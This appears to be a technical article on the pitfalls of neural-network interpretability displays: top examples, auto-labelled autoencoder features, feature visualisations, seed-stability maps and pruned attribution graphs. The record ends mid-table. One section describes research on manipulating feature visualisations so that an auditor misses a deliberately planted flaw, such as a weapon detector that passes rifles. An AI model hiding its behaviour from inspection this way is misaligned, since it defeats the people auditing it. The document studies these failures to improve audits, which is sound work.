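Two common displays show only what activates a neuron or feature most strongly, whereas a principal-component plot includes every data point. One is a list of top examples, which a researcher makes by running a large collection of texts or photographs through the network and picking the ten or so with the highest activation. The other is an artificial image that an optimiser builds to push the activation higher still. Both are easy to read, but they leave out nearly everything the neuron or feature does. For example, a list of ten sentences from a collection of 164,246 shows its response to only 0.006 per cent of them.

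### One neuron in three collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used lists of top examples to interpret neurons in BERT's last layer. BERT puts a marker token at the start of each sentence, and the team used that token's final vector of 768 numbers to represent the whole sentence. Each number is the activation of one neuron.

In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the top examples for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles or this way of phrasing a question. In the same model, the neuron's top examples from Wikipedia were sentences that began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber, and its top examples from novels described someone taking an object out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

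To find out how common this is, the team had two people look at each of 87 sets of ten sentences and note any property that several of the sentences shared. The annotators didn't know whether a set was a top ten or a random draw.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both people found a pattern (%) | Only one did (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80 | 8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82 | 18 |
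| Random sentences | 29 | 14 | 38 |

Across four collections (the fourth was a second sample of Wikipedia), a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

The top ten examples for a random direction were as easy to interpret as those for a neuron, even though a random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons and there is no reason for it to represent a concept. A clear theme in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent the theme.

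### Why a random direction has a theme

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the themes to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so a sentence far out in some direction tends to have similar sentences near it, and these fill the rest of the list of top examples. The theme changes between collections because each collection occupies its own region of the vector space. A linear classifier could usually predict a sentence's collection from its vector.

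To test the first part, the team compared the distances among top-ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 where people had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are small, so clustering may be only part of the explanation. Annotators also differed a lot, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

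A few odd sentences appear in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten for 56, and the most unusual 1 per cent of Quora questions take up 48 per cent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the team left these sentences out.

The team used the whole range of activations to show that some neurons do respond to the same thing in all four collections. They sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups, and counted common words in each group. By chance, a word's count would rise or fall steadily across the five groups in 2/5!, or 1.7 per cent, of cases. It did so for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs in each collection, and for 1.9 per cent in all four.

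That last figure resembles the chance level of 1.7 per cent, but that level applies to only one collection. A better check is whether the trends agree. If the four collections were unrelated, all four trends would agree in one case out of eight. They did so in about 84 per cent of cases. The words with the most such trends include "can", "is" and "are", which hardly anyone would pick as the theme of ten sentences.

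### Labels for features of an untrained model

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. Researchers therefore give each feature's top examples to a language model, which writes the label. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes software for automatic labelling, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model and about $200,000 with earlier methods. A feature dashboard usually presents the results on a page with the feature's label, its top examples with the active tokens highlighted, and often a score for the label.

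Fuzzing is one way to compute the score. A language model receives the label and a set of passages with some tokens marked, and judges in which passages the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed these scores for models that had never learned anything. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

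- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter and leave the network
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that the same word never looked the same twice

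The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 labelled and scored 100 random features from each autoencoder. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of randomised models about as well as those of trained ones in many settings.

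A likely reason is that random weights scramble a token's vector but don't erase the token's identity. "Trainers" goes in as the same vector every time, so a feature can pick it out after any number of random layers. In the model before training, one feature was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis, medical simulators and running shoes. In the fully randomised model, another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model labelled this feature as people or entities with authority over something, though the examples share only the string "Stark".

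A high score doesn't guarantee a correct label in a trained model either. The label for one first-layer feature describes words that start with "Re" and suggest repetition or return, but the feature's examples are the names Kreep, Kreikas, Kreber, Kregen and Kreiger. The label scored 0.961, presumably because a model can find the right tokens by matching the letters "re", even if the rest of the label is wrong.

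### What still separates trained from random

Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different tokens activate a feature. If pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation, the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, the average entropy increased from layer to layer. It was generally lower in randomised models and didn't increase with depth in the same way.

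The control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not evidence of learning. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high score. One such feature, in layer 20, responds to parts of celebrities' surnames, such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and its label scored 0.90.

The average fuzzing score also seems to be biased towards single-token features, which a random network has too. Heap and colleagues print sixteen sample dashboards for the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model. The four features from layers 0 and 4 have an average score of 0.94 and an average entropy of 0.10, while the four from layers 24 and 28 average 0.71 and 0.52. The sample is tiny, but if the bias is real, a team that chose between autoencoders by average score might select the one with the most trivial features.

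The entropy is limited too, because the team calculated it from the top examples. A feature that responds strongly to one token and weakly to a hundred others would still seem to respond to only one. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't show whether autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones.

### Images made by gradient ascent

For image models, researchers can go beyond existing photographs. They start with random noise x and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises a unit's activation f(x) fastest:

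x ← x + ε ∇f(x)

where ε is a small step size. Without further constraints, the result is usually a fine-grained pattern that means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore limit the kinds of pattern the optimiser can use, or shift, scale and rotate the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns survive. These constraints make the image readable, but they also influence what it looks like. The finished image is called a feature visualisation, although it can depict any unit of a network.

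Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this image has nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs. They started with Inception-V1, an image classifier, which has one unit F that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to doughnuts. They added a detector E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and wired up a new unit A that in effect computes

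A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and k is very large. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A behaves like the feather unit. During the optimisation, E is 0 and A behaves like the doughnut unit, so the visualisation shows a doughnut. The detector can easily distinguish the image being optimised from a photograph because the image looks artificial at every stage, from the initial noise to the final picture.

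Replacing D with a fixed pattern made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. Installing such circuits throughout the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Their other method needs no detector. Synthetic images activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so the team added units that stay inactive up to the highest level photographs reach and dominate above it. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had almost the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

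An inspector could discover these extra parts by examining the architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed that a network's owner can also manipulate the images by changing only its weights. They made the visualisation of ResNet-50's wolf-spider unit resemble a Dalmatian, which lowered the network's accuracy by one percentage point. They also built a weapon detector and deliberately made it classify assault rifles as harmless. After the manipulation, its rifle feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly, but the feature's visualisation showed a penguin, so an auditor who trusted that image would have missed the flaw.

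Real photographs were a better guide. About 91 of the 100 photographs that most activated the rifle feature stayed the same after the manipulation (an overlap of 0.84, measured as shared images divided by all images in either set), and none of the 100 showed a penguin. For the spider unit, about 72 stayed the same, but the new top photograph misleadingly showed a Dalmatian, the only one in the hundred. Geirhos and colleagues point out, citing another team's work, that lists of photographs can be manipulated too.

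### Different paths through an unmodified network

Most networks contain no such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They visualised units in its last layer, where each unit corresponds to a known class, and fed the resulting images back into the network. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

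They measured similarity as the rank correlation between two images' activations in a layer, rescaled so that 0 is the average for photographs of different classes and 1 is the average for photographs of the same class. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity increased only in the last third.

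Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations don't explain how the network processes photographs. Their results are good evidence that the network processes the two kinds of image differently, but the conclusion seems somewhat too strong. The correlation covers all the units in a layer, including those that respond to backgrounds and lighting, which photographs of cats share and a synthetic image lacks. A visualisation could therefore contain the pattern that matters for "cat" and still correlate poorly with the photographs. A more direct test would remove the earlier units that the visualisation activates most and measure whether the cat unit still responds to photographs of cats. The experiment also covers only the last layer, but people mostly need visualisations for hidden units, whose function they don't know.

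### What a maximum can establish

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method of this type can help someone predict a unit's activation for a new image. They treat the unit as a function f from images to activations, and assume that the visualisation is perfect, meaning that it returns the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with both values.

Someone who knows only the function's highest and lowest values can always guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. The theorem is that no method of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For every f, there is another function with the same visualisation for which the prediction is off by at least half the range on some image. This is true for neural networks in general, even if the function is known to be piecewise linear or to never decrease. A second theorem shows that the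 visualisation can't even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

An example with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, shows why. Compare

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Consider two functions of two pixels, f and g. Both have their minimum, 0, when both pixels are black, and their maximum, 1, when both are white. Their visualisations are therefore identical, but if only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The visualisation shows which way to change each pixel to raise the activation, but not which pixel matters more. Geirhos and colleagues found full guarantees only for constant functions and straight lines in one variable.

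The theorem shows that a visualisation alone can't guarantee a conclusion about what a unit responds to, but it doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead. Trained units are not arbitrary functions, so a researcher who sees dog faces in a visualisation may well be right that the unit responds to dogs. That inference depends on experience with similar networks.

### Displays as a source of hypotheses

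People usually defend both displays as ways to generate hypotheses. A display takes little effort to make, and a wrong hypothesis wastes only the effort of the experiment that refutes it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with examples from a dataset. Bareeva and colleagues cite work that used top examples or synthetic images to find neurons linked to undesirable behaviour and to detect backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model).

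This defence is reasonable if the experiment could refute the guess. More Quora questions would probably have supported the guess that neuron 221 detects questions about songs, and only a different collection exposed the error. The displays can also fail to suggest the right hypothesis. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a direction that combines ten concepts. Each of its ten top sentences might illustrate a different concept, so a reader would see no pattern.

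### A dashboard for the whole range

A better dashboard would begin with histograms of the feature's activations, one for each of several collections of text, with a logarithmic count axis. Below these, it would show examples drawn at random from bands across the whole activation range, including passages where the feature is inactive. It should also state the share of examples in each band that fit the feature's label.

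Suppose a feature labelled "contract law" is active on 20,000 tokens. The label fits all of the strongest 100, half of the next 1,900 and 5 per cent of the other 18,000. It would therefore fit all of the usual top ten examples, but it fits only 1,950 tokens overall, slightly under 10 per cent. Weak activations may affect the model less, so a dashboard should also show the share of the feature's total activation that falls on tokens the label fits.

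The reverse check is to look for passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. A few sentences with "return" and "renewal" would probably have exposed the mistake in the "Re" label. The page should also identify the autoencoder, since another training run may produce different features.

For image models, the researcher should mark the synthetic image's activation on the histogram of the photographs' activations. If the mark is far to the right of every photograph, the image shows how the unit behaves in a range it never reaches in normal use.

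The last panel should show which predictions change, by how much and in which collections, when the researcher turns the feature off or raises it to a level that occurs in real text. This panel also needs a chance level, as the results in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) show. The team trained autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2B in which each feature's output direction, its entry in the dictionary, had to stay close to a random starting value. They then used the features to edit facts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat its language as French. The restricted autoencoder scored 0.73 on these edits, and a normal one scored 0.72.

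The restriction was rather loose, however, because each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. That still allows a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction that training might favour, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the team fixed the output directions completely, the score was only 0.57 to 0.62. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success in changing the chosen fact and success in leaving other facts alone. Learned directions therefore help with editing, but a dashboard that reported 0.6 without the 0.5 baseline would make a nearly useless edit look like a moderate success.

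## Maps of how stable components are across training runs

Top examples, loadings and spectra all describe one trained network. A number called the seed sets the random weights that training starts from. Training the same architecture on the same data with another seed gives different weights but usually about the same accuracy. A stability map shows which components of one run have a counterpart in the others. For attention heads, it is a grid with one cell per head, arranged by layer. For each head, the researcher finds the most similar head in each of the other runs and colours the cell by the average similarity.

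The researcher has to search for the counterpart because heads have no natural order. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the output. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token tend to emerge after about 1,000 training steps in different runs of a small Pythia model, but that their positions vary considerably. Comparing layer 3, head 5 in one run with layer 3, head 5 in another would therefore show very little.

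### Attention heads in 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) produced the largest map of this kind in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 24 small model configurations 50 times each on 2 billion tokens of web text. The configurations varied in number of layers (2, 4 or 8), heads per layer (8 or 16), whether they included MLP layers, and which of two optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights) they used. The team also trained GPT-2 small five times with each optimiser, on 9 billion tokens.

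They compared heads by their attention patterns on 100 prompts. For head i in one run, the anchor, and head j in the same layer of another run, the similarity is

s(i, j) = average over prompts of cos(Aᵢ, Aⱼ)

where each pattern A is written out as one long list of numbers. The stability score of head i is its highest s(i, j) in each other run, averaged over those runs.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5 and rose again towards the output. This dip was typical of the deeper models. In those with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was also wider in deeper models. When matches could come from any layer, the scores rose slightly but the dip remained. The best matches still came mostly from a similar depth, though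 heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did.

AdamW, which uses weight decay to pull the weights towards zero throughout training, gave higher scores than plain Adam in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP layers and in every model without MLP layers. Prediction quality was almost the same with both optimisers.

Bali and colleagues infer that circuits are less universal than the models' similar outputs suggest, and that a circuit reported from one model may be specific to that model's random seed. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because they did not trace any circuit in more than one run. The attention patterns also leave out the output-value half of each head. If interventions support a circuit in one model, it correctly describes that model even if the others differ, but low stability is a reason not to generalise from it.

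### Unrelated heads with similar patterns

A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret because Bali and colleagues report no chance level. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated patterns overlap. Take a head that gives all its attention to a single earlier token at every position, and another that spreads its attention evenly. For a prompt of T tokens, their cosine is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) / T)

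which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Two heads that always attend to the first and to the previous token have a cosine of 2/T, or 0.40 and 0.04, because they have no choice but to agree on the first two rows. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 words, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall would occur even for heads that have nothing in common.

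Evenly spread attention raises stability scores the most. Xu found that untrained heads in Pythia spread their attention over all positions, so a stability map of untrained models would probably be bright in every cell.

Flatter attention may also explain part of the higher stability under AdamW. Smaller query weights give smaller attention scores, which the softmax turns into flatter patterns. Suppose two heads each attend over ten tokens, and each head scores a different token 4 higher than the other nine before the softmax. The cosine similarity between their attention weights is 0.04. If weight decay halves the lead to 2, the similarity rises to 0.36, although the heads still attend most to different tokens.

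The same objection applies to the link that the team found between large query weights and low stability. For the 18 configurations with at least four layers, the correlation was always negative, from −0.03 to −0.96. (The eight values of exactly 1 or −1 for two-layer models mean nothing, since any two points lie on a line.)

Redundancy within a layer could also explain much of the dip. If all eight heads in a layer attend mainly to the first token in every run, each will almost perfectly match any head in that layer of another run. Bali and colleagues compared heads within single models and found them most alike in early and late layers and most distinct in the middle, a pattern much like the stability profile. A head's average similarity to all heads of the same layer in the other run would be a useful baseline. The best match is evidence of a specific counterpart only to the extent that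 it exceeds this baseline.

### The best of many matches

Searching for a best match inflates similarity even when the candidates are random. In 64 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 0.125. The largest of 144 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.63 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.33, but random cosines have slightly shorter tails, so the exact figure is closer to 0.32. The average best match is 0.20 with 12 candidates, and about 0.35 with 144 candidates when signs are ignored, as is usual for singular directions.

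*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyses this effect for comparisons of whole layers. If chance similarities have a spread of σ and the researcher reports the highest of M, the inflation can grow roughly as σ√(log M). Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so they can seem more alike for this reason alone. Similarly, a map of 16-head layers has a higher chance level than a map of 8-head layers. Bali and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap between stable and unstable layers in their 16-head models, which could be partly due to the extra candidate heads.

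The search also lets several heads in the anchor share one match. If the anchor had five copies of a head and the other run had only one, the map would show five bright cells. A one-to-one assignment would leave four of the copies with poorer matches.

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads. They compared heads by the cosine between their attention patterns, but measured the residual stream by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high if the same pairs of inputs are similar in both models. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA has a positive baseline even for unrelated data, and that this baseline grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. For linear CKA and random data that vary equally in all directions, the baseline is about d/(n + d) for d dimensions and n inputs, or 0.84 for 512 dimensions and 100 inputs. This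 figure doesn't carry over directly to Bali and colleagues' results, because they used a non-linear version of CKA and real activations vary mostly in fewer directions. Still, plotting CKA values and cosines on one axis can't show which component is more stable, because the two measures have different chance levels.

### Autoencoders that learn different features

Stability matters more for sparse autoencoders, because people often treat their features as the units the model uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

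A feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired features from two training runs one-to-one using the Hungarian algorithm, which maximises the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

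By this definition, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share was 30 per cent. The best of 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15, so chance matches are not a concern here.

The team then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. About 35 per cent of the features in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and this share seemed to level off above zero as they added seeds. Features overlapped less between larger dictionaries and more after longer training. TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders, which are trained with a penalty on total activation.

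Features without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and was active on small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

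### What an average over seeds hides

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues followed this up in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) with 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the runs, but this number describes the features badly. About 52 per cent of them reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. A single autoencoder with a 75 per cent overlap could not have revealed these groups. (The figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent at least partly because the studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and because Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder directions to match.)

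The map of attention heads has the same weakness. Because it shows averages, a head with a similarity of 0.70 in every other run gets the same colour as one with 0.95 in half of the runs and 0.45 in the rest. The first has a roughly similar head in every run, while the second has a close match in only half of them. For one architecture, Bali and colleagues also print heat maps with a separate cell for each pairing of a head with another run, which are more informative than the averages.

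Gerasimov and colleagues also found that, although unstable features rarely reappear individually, the subspace they span in one run fits the unstable features of other runs almost as well as its own. This may be because the subspace is fixed but the axes within it are not, as with singular directions whose singular values are nearly equal. In an artificial dataset with 80 features in general position and 20 in a shared plane, autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The team doesn't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

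As a control, autoencoders were also trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, and they had almost no stable features across a wide range of cosine cut-offs. So measuring stability across seeds can reveal a problem that the label scores of Heap and colleagues did not reveal.

Instability has several possible remedies. ReLU autoencoders had under 1 per cent unstable features in this study, but explained only 83 to 86 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the main TopK version. More training helped less, with about 8 per cent of features still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The study proposes pooling the features of several autoencoders, removing near-duplicates, and starting a new autoencoder from those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoder explained almost as much variance as a normal one, but this method requires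 training several autoencoders first. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes replacing the autoencoder with sparse coding, which it ranks first for consistency in an image model, whether features are matched by direction or by the images that activate them.

### The same direction with a different effect

Two features can have a high cosine between their decoder directions and still respond to different inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that features with identical directions may never be active together, and that features with perpendicular directions may always be active together, even if both autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly. For instance, a feature for dogs might respond only to outdoor photographs in one run and only to indoor ones in another.

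*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested how often features matched across training runs have the same effect. Li trained five autoencoders for each of three settings in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li then removed a feature, separately removed its match from another run, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature.

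Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used autoencoders with random decoder directions, so the successes are not due to chance. But each autoencoder was trained on only 4,000 images, and more training might improve agreement.

Li's formula for the layer where the features act shows how demanding this test is. If c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ the cosine of the activations over all image patches, and r the ratio of their overall strengths, the relative squared error is

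1 + r² − 2rcρ

At the best possible r, this error equals 1 − c²ρ², so cρ must be at least 0.87 to meet Li's limit of 0.25. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual cut-off for a match, would fail at this layer even if they were active on exactly the same patches. Later layers can change the error, but a rule based on this formula correctly predicted the result at the output for at least 98.7 per cent of pairs in each setting.

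### Stable, important and correctly labelled

Stability also doesn't measure importance, and the relationship between the two varies across components. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from their reconstructions of GPT-2's activations, and separately removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being used less often. Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions much more.

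Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found something similar for neurons with close counterparts across five models. Setting these neurons, about 5 per cent of the total, to zero changed the predictions substantially, while doing the same to a control group had little effect. The paper describes the control group as all the remaining neurons, but it would be surprising if GPT-2 could lose 95 per cent of its neurons with so little damage, so the group was perhaps a smaller sample. The effect was also far larger in the first layer than elsewhere, so the overall result is weak evidence about stable neurons in later layers.

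Bali and colleagues report the opposite tendency for attention heads in later layers, where the unstable heads mattered more. This evidence is weak. Within each layer, they correlated each head's stability with the damage from removing it, and they describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

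Stability also doesn't confirm that a component's label is correct. A researcher who reads the same top examples in every run will repeat the same mistake, so the wrong label for the "Re" feature, for instance, could reappear under every seed.

### A map with a chance level, a spread and an effect

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) provide a good model for such a map in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared neurons across five GPT-2 models by correlating their activations on 100 million tokens. They took each neuron's best correlation in another model and subtracted its best correlation in a randomly rotated version of that model's layers. Rotation mixes the neurons but keeps the information in the layer, so the difference measures whether individual neurons correspond. The difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304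 neurons in GPT-2 medium. They also plotted each neuron's best correlation in the most similar model against its best correlation in the least similar one. The average gap was only 0.05, so averaging across models lost little information in this case.

Attention patterns need a different null model. The researcher could use prompts of equal length, shuffle them so that each pattern in one run is paired with the pattern for a different prompt in the other, and search for the best match again. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes two requirements for comparisons of layers. The shuffle must be the same for every layer, and each repeat must include the search for the maximum. Heads that attend purely by position would still match after shuffling, so their chance level would be close to 1. Their similarity would still be real, but it wouldn't depend on the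 words in the prompts. A second null model, made from untrained networks, would show how much similarity comes from evenly spread attention.

The map should show the raw score next to a chance level calculated separately for each layer. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting for chance removed most of the apparent convergence between larger models in global measures such as CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that correcting a maximum over layers can reverse a trend with model size, because the layer pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold for every pair.

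The table has invented results for three heads, each compared with 49 other runs.

| Head | Average best match | Chance level | Runs with a match above 0.9 | Rise in loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.97 | 0.95 | 49 | 0.00 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.02 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.35 | 24 | 0.15 |

On an ordinary stability map, P would be the brightest cell, and Q and R would look identical. A better map could colour each cell by the excess over chance, which would make P pale. A row of 49 thin strips inside each cell, sorted by similarity, would distinguish Q from R. The size of a dot could show the effect of removing the head, and an error bar or second ring could show how much that effect varies across prompts. R would stand out as a head that matters in this model but is missing from about half of the others. To find out whether those models lack R's function or perform it elsewhere,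 the researcher would have to remove their best-matching heads too and compare the changes in the output, as Li did for features.

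## Circuit diagrams drawn from pruned attribution graphs

A circuit diagram shows how components connect, whereas a stability map rates them one at a time. Boxes represent components and arrows represent the effects between them, with the prompt at the bottom and the model's answer at the top. Many recent diagrams start from an attribution graph, a far larger graph of estimated effects for a single prompt. To make the diagram, a researcher deletes most of the graph's nodes and nearly all of its edges, merges many of the remaining nodes, and names the results.

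The usual method comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) then introduced a software library for finding such circuits in other models.

### A replacement for the MLP layers

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues replace them with features. A sparse autoencoder would only rewrite the activations at one point in the network. They use a transcoder instead, which receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict its output through a small number of active features. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

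aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ holds the feature activations, and ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on active features.

The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. For Haiku, 30 million features left an error of 21.7 per cent. When the team ran the research model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers, the most likely next token was the same as before on 50 per cent of the test prompts. (They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes the easy ones.)

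The local replacement model corrects these errors for a single prompt. It adds the missing part of each MLP output back in as a constant, and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. Its output then matches the original model's exactly. This match is built in, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Its developers compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and departs from it further away.

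### Effects that add up

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens, and the errors. An error node stands for whatever the transcoder failed to predict at one layer and token position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show what caused the error.

The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ wₛₜ

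where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ measures how strongly the output of s feeds into t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Because the remaining nonlinearities are frozen, the total input to t, before its threshold, is simply the sum of its incoming edges.

In one of the team's examples, the research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The published diagram has three main paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to "DAG", through features that promote the right letter in the right place. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

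### Pruning by cumulative influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to one. If A is the resulting table, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. They sort the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest until these account for 80 per cent of the total. A similar step keeps the edges that account for 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

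The team calls its thresholds arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. It also published four versions of the graph for another acronym prompt. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by influence, that the displayed nodes account for.

| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
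| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

A reader of the 27-node version would probably describe a simpler mechanism than a reader of the 236-node version, although both come from the same calculation.

A small invented graph shows what pruning can remove. It has a token T, features A, B and C, an error node E, and one output. The output receives +6 from A, −3 from B and +1 from E. A receives +4 from C and +1 from T, while B and C get all their input from T. When the absolute values of each node's inputs are scaled to sum to 1, A supplies 0.6 of the output's input, B 0.3 and E 0.1. T reaches the output through A, through B, and through C then A, so its influence is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.90.

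| Node | Influence | Running share (%) |
|---|---|---|
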